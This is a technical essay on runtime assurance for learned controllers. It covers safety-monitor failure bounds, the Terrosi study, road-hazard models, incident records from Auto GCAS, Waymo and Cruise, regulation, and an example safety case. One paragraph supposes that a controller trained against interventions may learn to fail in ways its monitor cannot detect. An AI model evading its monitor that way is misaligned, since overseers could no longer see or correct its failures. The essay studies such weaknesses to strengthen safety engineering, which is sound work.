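If the emergency brake gets its distances from the learned detector's object list, every truck the detector misses is a shared-cause failure and counts towards M. Separate sensors reduce M, but not to zero. Suppose one in a hundred of the controller's failures has a cause, such as heavy spray, that also blinds the monitor's lidar. If the controller fails once per 100 hours, M is 10⁻⁴ per hour, about nine-tenths of the bound, however well engineers have verified the monitor's code.

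The monitor can also be a learned program. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes one that takes the same inputs as the component it checks and predicts how risky that component's output is. Testers will almost certainly find cases that such a monitor gets wrong, and a single missed failure shows that it is imperfect. P is then 1, and the bound becomes M + F, the same as without a monitor. A learned monitor may still prevent many crashes, but its developer has to measure how many by testing it together with the controller.

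That measurement holds only for one version of the controller. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages. They paired each stage with the same monitor, a conventional program that used lidar to trigger emergency braking, and ran 2,400 scenarios. The table compares two of the stages, averaged over four levels of traffic.

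| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Further training made the controller safer on its own but made the monitored car less safe. The network had learned to handle many of the situations the monitor could also handle, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. In the lightest traffic, the share of crashes the monitor prevented fell from 76 to 57 per cent. A developer who assumed this share had stayed the same would have underestimated the crash rate at the fifth stage by 39 per cent.

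Terrosi and colleagues say this proves that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their car crashed every few kilometres, and the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Even so, the result means that a developer can't measure the monitor's success rate once and multiply it by each new controller's failure rate to estimate the monitor's benefit.

The network in this experiment never received the monitor's alarms during training. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using them would make the effect stronger, but it plausibly could. Developers penalize a controller for every intervention to stop it from relying on its filter. This teaches the controller to avoid alarms, either by driving more safely or by failing in ways that the monitor does not detect. Such training also undermines step 3 of the derivation, because a fault in the monitor can now affect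 how often the controller fails. To keep the bound valid, an assessor would have to use the failure rate of a controller trained against a faulty monitor, which may be higher than with a perfect monitor.

### A model of hazards on the road

Peter Popov and researchers at Intel Labs modelled the sequence from a hazard on the road to an accident. In their basic model, which Popov presents in the 2026 keynote, a car meets about 197 hazards an hour. They estimated this rate from drone recordings of German motorways. The car's perception detects each hazard at once, detects it late or misses it, and an accident follows with a small probability.

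In 9,100 hours, a little over a year of continuous driving, the car meets about 1.8 million hazards. Suppose an accident follows one in a million of the hazards that the car detects correctly, because the safety monitor fails. The chance of at least one accident is then about 83 per cent. At one in 100,000, an accident is practically certain. (Popov's slide appears to swap these two results.)

Perception failures had much less effect than unreliable monitors. When the researchers varied the risk of an accident after a late detection, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours stayed below 4 per cent. Overlooking a hazard for three seconds instead of one made no visible difference, and neither did false alarms. Popov concludes that unreliable monitors have "the most dramatic impact" on safety.

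This ranking depends heavily on numbers that the researchers assumed because they found no suitable data. If perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the car overlooks about 180 in 9,100 hours. If one in 10,000 of these late detections leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.018. The assumed monitor failures apply to nearly all 1.8 million hazards, so a monitor that fails once in a million hazards leads to an expected 1.8 accidents. The expected number from late detections would be the same if one in a hundred led to an accident.

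Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, add junctions and two speed ranges, and treat accidents above 15 m/s as serious. In this model, the same perception error rate affects safety more in some driving conditions than in others. It doesn't include false alarms, and its hazard rates come from human drivers, who may get into different situations than a learned controller would.

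Such a model is more useful for setting targets than for ranking components. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour at 197 hazards an hour, a monitor that must handle every hazard could fail on only about one in two billion of them. If it has to act only when the learned controller fails, once in 100 hours, it could fail on one in 100,000 of those failures. A developer who wants the easier target has to show that the controller handles all the other hazards, which again requires an estimate of F.

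## How have monitors and fallbacks performed in use?

Popov and colleagues found no suitable data on how often a car's safety monitor fails, so they had to assume a rate. Systems in service have not provided a reliable figure either, but their records show which design assumptions hold in practice. Some protections worked as planned. Others failed because no monitor detected the situation, the fallback was wrong for it, or the fallback worked for one vehicle but not for a whole fleet.

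### Ground avoidance on the F-16

In Auto GCAS, the system that pulls a fighter jet up before it hits the ground, the untrusted controller is a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning voice and radio calls from the instructor, who was flying nearby, had no effect. During the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in about three seconds at its earlier rate of descent.

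The monitor uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the ground along the jet's projected path, so both had to be accurate. The monitor also had to trigger the fallback while the jet still had enough height to pull out of the dive. These conditions were met, and unlike the voice warning and the radio calls, they didn't depend on the pilot being conscious.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the automatic ground collision avoidance system with Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The latest rescue in that count was in July 2020, so the total may be higher now. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes work to expand and upgrade the system but gives no newer total.

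The U.S. Air Force reports that testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures before the system entered service. This supports a failure probability of at most about 0.0018 per demand by the 3/n rule, if the staged dives resembled real ones. The ten rescues add little evidence because they are few and a count of rescues leaves out any failures.

The designers limited unwanted activations mainly by triggering the system as late as possible. In its first rescue, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep ground attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it. This is reasonable for a trained person, who may know that the system has made a mistake. A learned controller should not be able to override the system, because the error that made a recovery necessary could also lead the controller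 to cancel it.

Pilots also need rescuing very rarely. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, so ten rescues in about six years is roughly one per several hundred aircraft-years. If a learned controller flew 600 of these jets for 250 hours a year each and needed a rescue every 100 flight hours, a failure probability of 0.0018 per demand would mean losing nearly three jets a year. Protection that is adequate for human pilots may be inadequate for a controller that relies on it more often.

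The Air Force has also developed a system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. Mid-air collisions cause about a quarter of F-16 losses. AFRL showed in flight tests in 2017 that the combined system was suitable for operations. But it stayed out of service because it needs reliable measurements of where the other jets are, and AFRL had no operationally suitable data link with enough speed and encryption to provide them.

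### Aircraft taxiing with badly trained networks

In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the avionics company Collins Aerospace tested runtime assurance on a problem set by Boeing, with a neural network as the untrusted controller. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how the network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steered by this estimate. The runtime assurance had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it needlessly on the runway.

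Three monitors estimated the same distance without machine learning:

- **GPS.** This monitor added up velocity readings over time. It was the preferred source.
- **Computer vision.** This one found the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and its estimate could correct the GPS position.
- **Inertial sensors.** This monitor added up acceleration readings, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system used it only when the other two were unavailable.

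The order of preference makes sense because adding up readings also adds up their errors. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.1 m/s would put the GPS estimate six metres off, while a constant acceleration error of only 0.01 m/s² would put the inertial estimate 18 metres off.

A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and a second program used that monitor's estimate to command the aircraft to move at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance. It also allowed time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's confidence to rise, which could make a halt unnecessary. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and the system used this check to decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting. The engineers generated the selector and the command program from formal specifications,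 with proofs that both programs were correct.

To provoke errors, Collins trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to maintain safety in both demonstrations. He does not say how many runs, runway departures or needless stops there were, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism can work but not how much it lowers the risk.

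Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because GPS and a painted line give the aircraft's position without machine learning. But if conventional programs can find the centreline, the aircraft may not need the network. The network is worth having only if it is more accurate than the monitors or works more of the time. A monitor can be less accurate because it only has to detect when the aircraft is metres off course.

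The next phase of the project dealt with avoiding other aircraft. A plane in flight cannot halt, so Collins planned a conventional avoidance program as the fallback.

### Learned control in dogfights and data centres

Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. DARPA and the US Air Force began these flights in December 2022, and in September 2023 a learned controller flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, but DARPA reported in April 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights.

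The fallback was therefore a person, the reverse of Auto GCAS, and the dogfights did not test whether that person would have taken over in time. The record is also short, with only 21 test flights in the programme up to September 2023. Even if nobody had intervened in any of them, the 3/n rule implies that the true rate at which intervention is needed could be as high as about one flight in seven. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so there is even less evidence for any single version.

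*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned controller that Google has used to cool its data centres, where the fallback is much easier to provide. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predict how possible settings would affect energy use and recommend the most efficient ones that meet the safety constraints. The system discards low-confidence recommendations, and a local controller checks the rest against the operators' limits. If the learned controller breaks a constraint or loses communication, or if an operator switches it off, the plant returns to its conventional rules.

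Energy savings rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months, even though the designers had restricted the controller to a narrow operating range. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) later reported savings of 9 and 13 per cent at two other facilities.

The assumptions are easier to meet in cooling than in driving. Temperatures usually change over minutes, which leaves time to detect and reverse a bad setting. The fallback had also run the same plant in the same conditions for years before the learned controller was installed. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the plant returned to the fallback, so the savings they report show that the arrangement is useful but not how often its protections fail.

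### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, driverless Waymo cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. An emergency brake gives little protection against this, because a lane behind a row of cones can be empty for hundreds of metres. A monitor that checks only stopping distance would let a car enter at speed and intervene only once a worker or a machine was in the way.

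The first incidents were in Phoenix. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones there once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

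Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If it failed to recognise the zone, the car had no signal that a response was needed. Better perception would fix that, but it would not fix wrong priorities, which may have led the car to drive between cones it had detected to avoid another hazard.

The June recall covered all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority, and added a degraded mode in which a car slows down when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the return to late July, perhaps because passenger rides resumed later than other driving.

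The incidents continued in the autumn, and Waymo's first software change in November did not stop them either.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to keep cars away from closed lanes |
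| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 closed-lane incidents in the new filing, eight of them between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's account of the 6 November update and the three incidents that followed it.

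In the incident with the police, officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while a crew clears debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. The road ahead of a traffic break is usually clear, so a program that uses only distances and speeds may classify overtaking as safe.

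California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson said the reason was that cars kept entering construction zones where workers and equipment were present (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department reached this conclusion despite the corrective actions Waymo had already taken (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

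The two filings list 24 closed-lane incidents. At least 18 of them happened on four days, if the eight early-autumn incidents include the three cars of 5 November, as they presumably do. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake at the same closure. The incidents are therefore far from independent, and a fleet can go for weeks without one and then have seven in a day.

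The protection that eventually worked came from a safety committee at Waymo, which reviewed the incidents in April and May and restricted freeway driving across the fleet. In effect, the committee was the monitor and the restriction was the fallback, but the committee took far longer to react than a monitor in a car. It first met on 20 April, nine days after the first Phoenix incident and one day after the next five. In May it met the day after the incidents, when all seven cars had already entered the closed lanes.

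Waymo is using the same fallback in the November freeway recall and, according to Rivers, its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. This suits a whole fleet because the cars can still use city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The other November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The cars rightly stopped for police hand signals but sometimes started again too soon, which resembles a fallback with a poor release condition. Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic. A cautious rule would keep the car stopped until it had positive evidence that it could go, though this might leave some cars stuck after the officer had left. Both recalls cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars, and one still had no permanent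 fix by 30 November.

### When the fallback is wrong for the situation

A car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through. A better detector would not have solved the problem, because slowing down is a reasonable response to poor grip or a short view ahead, but a car that only slows still drives into deep water.

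The fallback did more damage in a collision involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The car had detected the collision. Cruise explained in a recall filing the following month, covering 950 cars, that the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond to that by pulling over out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated, found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

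Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, provided the car can move without hurting anyone. Here that assumption depended on the same perception software that had lost track of the pedestrian, so a perception error also led to the wrong choice of fallback. A simpler rule would keep the car still after any possible contact with a person until someone has checked around and underneath it. This would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily, but the car would not need to locate the person.

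Testing would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver, so at those rates the chance of at least one such collision was about 5 to 39 per cent. A developer can examine the response with less effort by listing the situations in which each fallback could do harm, as STPA does for commands.

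California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### A power failure across a fleet

Waymo cars occasionally request confirmation from a remote agent at a dark traffic light. This fallback had been adequate for single cars, which lose little time if an agent is free, but it failed in the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, when so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

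A few days later, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. This count and the city's count of over 1,500 stalled cars may not cover the same period or area, and a stalled car can block others. But if each stall had been one failed attempt to cross, the cars would have succeeded in about four attempts out of five. That success rate might be tolerable with one broken light and an agent waiting, but across a blacked-out city the failures left cars standing in streets that were already congested.

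The response depended on the cars not all requesting confirmation at the same time, but the traffic lights shared a power supply and went dark together. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A test with one car at one dark light could not have revealed the problem, because that car would have received its answer promptly.

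Waymo's withdrawal from freeways shows that a fleet-wide response can work, but the conditions were easier than during the blackout. Waymo could reroute future trips, and no car needed an individual answer from a person. During the blackout, the cars were already on the affected streets, and many needed an answer before they could move.

### Unreported near misses

All these records consist mainly of events that somebody noticed and either chose or was required to report. Public counts may omit cases where a pilot pulls up just before Auto GCAS would have acted, as well as needless activations that the pilot dismisses. Federal reporting rules for automated vehicles cover crashes, so a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything can go unrecorded outside the company. Another driver happened to film the Waymo car at the traffic break, and the video circulated widely.

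A lack of injuries is also weak evidence when there are few incidents. None of the 11 closed-lane entries in the November recall led to a collision, but if the entries were independent, that result would still be compatible with a collision in up to 24 per cent of such entries. The true limit is higher because several cars entered on the same day, so the 11 entries provide less evidence than 11 independent trials would.

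Waymo's low overall crash rate does not settle the question either, since it leaves freeways out.

No public account of these systems gives the total number of dangerous situations the vehicles met, including those in which the monitor did not trigger and no accident followed. Auto GCAS comes closest, because its testers created the dangerous situations themselves and could count them all.

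## What must be shown before and after deployment?

Service records give no reliable failure rate for a monitor or a fallback, so a developer seeking permission to deploy a learned controller has to argue for its safety in another way. The usual proposal is that the developer supplies rigorous evidence for the monitor and the fallback controller, and in return the regulator accepts weaker evidence for the learned controller. ASTM's drone standard presents runtime assurance this way, as an alternative to assurance during design.

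### Reasons for the trade, and an objection

Reviewers of conventional aircraft software trace the source code back to written requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, explains that training makes this impossible, because nobody can trace the details of a trained network to what the aircraft needs it to do. A short monitor program can still go through the conventional review, and its guarantee about physical motion holds whatever the network's error rate. Certifying the monitor instead of the network also lets developers improve the network after approval, or use a component whose source code they cannot obtain.

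Monitoring may lead developers to accept a poor controller, because they have less reason to fix mistakes that they expect the fallback to catch. A poor controller also triggers the fallback more often and makes mistakes that the monitor was not designed to detect, such as driving into an empty but closed lane. ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to compensate for a poor controller, but it exempts the learned controller from its requirements for rigour. A regulator who accepts this exemption should therefore also set a maximum failure rate for the learned controller.

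### Aviation: drafts and guidance

ARP6983/ED-324 will be the first aviation standard for developing machine-learning components. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The version that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 applies to the learned part itself, but covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It allows these networks only up to development assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure would be major but not hazardous or catastrophic. An analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

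The limit makes the monitor and fallback more important. ARP4754, the existing guidelines for developing aircraft systems, lets one part of a function have level C if an independent part has level A, the strictest. This applies even when the function's failure would be catastrophic. A learned controller could therefore qualify in principle with a level A monitor and fallback, but not alone. This relaxes the requirements less than ASTM's approach does, because the learned part still needs substantial evidence of its own.

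EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has published guidance and begun to turn it into rules. Its concept paper covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, but not systems that act on their own, and calls for monitoring a network's inputs, outputs and internal representation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the paper's second issue to March 2024. The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out a general framework. It appeared on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

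The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning during use, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It is a plan rather than a rule, so it does not oblige manufacturers to provide a monitor or a fallback.

### Road vehicles: the United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the same rules for automated driving under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Japan and EU members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries outside that system, such as the United States and China.

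Neither regulation binds carmakers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The global regulation takes effect only through national law, and the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

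UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that the UN rules rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. According to Sidley, the draft set no numerical performance limits but required manufacturers to define the operational design domain, investigate safety-relevant events in service and report them to the authorities.

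The fallback must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out in April that the draft required a report when a car failed to reach this condition, but not when it stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. In September, the UK raised questions that were still open, including how to define the condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of regulatory documents.

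Another clause in the draft required a car to stay where it was after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move, which would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that such a person may not be nearby. It also objected that nobody can measure whether a car drives as well as "a competent and careful human driver", the draft's general standard. Later draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose and explain their own method of comparison. This makes the standard usable, but manufacturers' claims may be hard to compare.

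The working group is still discussing rules for end-to-end models, whose decisions are hard to reconstruct after an accident. The UK has also suggested new requirements for what a car does when expected remote help doesn't arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

Two voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. UL 4600 calls for a safety case covering a complete autonomous product, but does not prescribe the product's design. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the car industry's ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, and covers training data, the safety argument and measures during operation. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

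### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require them, and it sets no maximum error rate.

The article does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a law postponing the high-risk obligations took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first of them would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

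Even then, the article will apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly. They remain under their own safety laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to this obligation.

### A safety case for the example car

Almost all these documents leave the developer to argue that a particular system is safe enough. A safety case does this by stating a claim, an argument for it and the evidence behind each step. Popov notes that no developer could justify a claim covering all driving conditions, so the claim has to name the operational design domain. For the example car, one claim could be:

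*On dry, mapped city streets in clear daylight, at up to 20 m/s, the car hits a stationary obstacle in its lane less than once in 100,000 hours.*

The argument allows the learned controller to fail. Let F be the rate at which it would hit such an obstacle without the emergency brake. When it fails, the monitor triggers inside the recoverable set and the braking controller stops the car. A crash then requires one of the following:

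- a fault in the monitor's or the braking controller's program, with probability P;
- a failure of the emergency brake despite correct programs, for instance because the lidar misses the obstacle, with probability q once the learned controller has failed;
- a cause that disables both sides, at rate M.

This extends Littlewood and Rushby's bound to

crash rate ≤ M + F × (P + q)

If M is 10⁻⁶ per hour and P and q are both 10⁻³, F can be at most 4.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one failure in 222 hours, to meet the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is the limit that, according to the objection to the trade, the controller must meet. A controller that fails more often does not qualify, however well engineers have verified the monitor.

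| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assessor's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope: the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, takeover takes at most 0.5 s, and distance is accurate to 2 m | Brake tests with worn tyres and a full load, timed takeovers, lidar calibration | 5% |
| Monitor and fallback programs: P is at most 10⁻³ | Proof that the code meets its specification, and an independent review of the specification | 10% |
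| Emergency brake in use: q is at most 10⁻³ | 3,000 obstacles that the learned controller missed, with no failure by the brake | 5% |
| Shared causes: M is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour | Failure rates of the hydraulics and power supply, and a search of the cut sets | 5% |
| Learned controller: F is at most 4.5 × 10⁻³ per hour | 667 hours of representative driving without a failure | 5% |

The numbers are invented, and the doubts are judgements, not the confidence levels of the tests. The doubts add up to 30 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 70 per cent sure of the claim. That is too little for a large fleet, but it might justify running a few cars with trained drivers on board. The record of those cars would reduce some of the doubts, but more driving would do little to reduce the largest one, which is about faults in the programs.

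This is only one branch of a full case. The developer needs others for pedestrians, closed lanes and needless braking, among other hazards.

### Safety performance indicators

At the claimed rate, 100 cars driving ten hours a day would hit one obstacle every 100 days. An operator who waited for crashes would discover far too late that the claim was wrong. UL 4600 therefore uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. When an indicator crosses its limit, the claim no longer has support, even if nobody has been hurt.

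| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 6 m/s² | Deceleration in every emergency stop | One lower value |
| Takeover takes at most 0.5 s | Time from trigger to braking | One longer time |
| The car stays in its operational design domain | Driving in rain or darkness | Any |
| F is at most 4.5 × 10⁻³ per hour | Interventions that a replay shows would have been crashes | Ten in 1,000 hours |

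A single measurement can disprove any of the first three claims. The last is statistical, because even if F is exactly at its maximum, ten or more such interventions would occur by chance in about 2 per cent of 1,000-hour periods.

The operator should also count all interventions and set upper and lower limits on their number. Suppose the monitor normally intervenes 20 times in 1,000 hours. At that rate, a count of 32 or more would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, but if the rate doubled, it would occur about nine times in ten. A count of ten or fewer would be almost as unusual at the normal rate, and the operator should then check other sensors' recordings for failures that the monitor missed.

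Other indicators are meant to detect risky driving before any intervention. The European Commission tested two on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A crash scored as riskier than normal driving 88 per cent of the time on following distance and 83 per cent of the time on time to collision. However, the dataset records human drivers, and a learned controller can make mistakes that neither measure would reveal, such as entering a closed lane.

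### Claims reopened by an update

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence for one configuration may not remain valid after a material change. A safety case shows which evidence the developer has to replace.

| Change | Claims to test again | Claims that normally stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | F and q | Envelope, P |
| New brakes or tyres | Envelope, q and M | P |
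| New lidar | Envelope, q and M | F, if the network does not use the lidar |
| New monitor program | P, q and the takeover time | F, if training did not involve the monitor |

After retraining, q must be estimated again because the obstacles that the new network misses may be harder for the emergency brake to handle, an effect that Terrosi and colleagues observed. The developer therefore needs 3,000 misses by the new network as well as 667 hours of driving. Twenty test cars, each driving eight hours a day, would finish the 667 hours in just over four days.

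ASTM's standard is meant to keep changes to an approval small when a developer upgrades the learned part. The Netherlands has proposed a similar approach for cars, with regulators overseeing how a company manages its AI models instead of renewing the approval for each update. Either could work for claims that don't depend on the network. But the company should still have to produce new results for F and q before releasing each update, whether or not a regulator reviews them.

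### Widening and narrowing the envelope

A developer will eventually want to drive faster, in rain or on new roads. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the UN draft was unclear about such changes after certification. A workable rule is to widen the envelope in stages:

1. **Change one condition.** For example, allow rain but keep the same streets.
2. **Redraw the envelope.** If rain cuts the lidar's range to 40 metres and braking to 4 m/s², the car has coverage only up to 14.1 m/s, so the wet stage starts with a limit of 14 m/s.
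3. **Test the reopened claims in the new condition.** Trained drivers stay on board for 667 wet hours without a failure, or about 1,050 if there is one. The emergency brake faces 3,000 misses recorded in rain.
4. **Release in small steps.** The developer decides in advance how many hours within the indicator limits each increase in the fleet requires.

Hours on dry roads do not count in the third step. Each condition must meet the target on its own, so good results in dry weather cannot hide a high failure rate in the rain.

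Deploying in small steps limits the harm if the safety case is wrong. If the true crash rate were 100 times the claimed one, ten cars driving ten hours a day would have a crash about every ten days, while a thousand cars would have about ten a day.

Narrowing the envelope should be much quicker than widening it. Widening requires evidence for every reopened claim, but one failed assumption is enough reason to return to the largest earlier envelope that does not depend on it. Suppose a car brakes at only 3.5 m/s² on a wet road. By the same calculation, coverage would end at 13.2 m/s. Lowering the limit to 13 m/s would be a mistake, because the measurement shows that the developer does not know how weak wet braking can get. The operator should suspend driving in rain until new tests establish a lower bound on wet braking. If every stage depends on the failed assumption, as it would if the braking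 program had a fault, all the cars have to stop at places chosen in advance.

A suspended stage should reopen only through the same four steps, even after an engineer has installed a fix. Under this rule, Waymo would have taken its cars off the freeways after the first closed-lane incident in April 2026. In November, it would have kept them off until tests showed that its software change worked, without waiting for California's freeway ban. An operator following the rule will sometimes withdraw cars because of a harmless event, but it loses little service when they can keep working in the earlier envelope.
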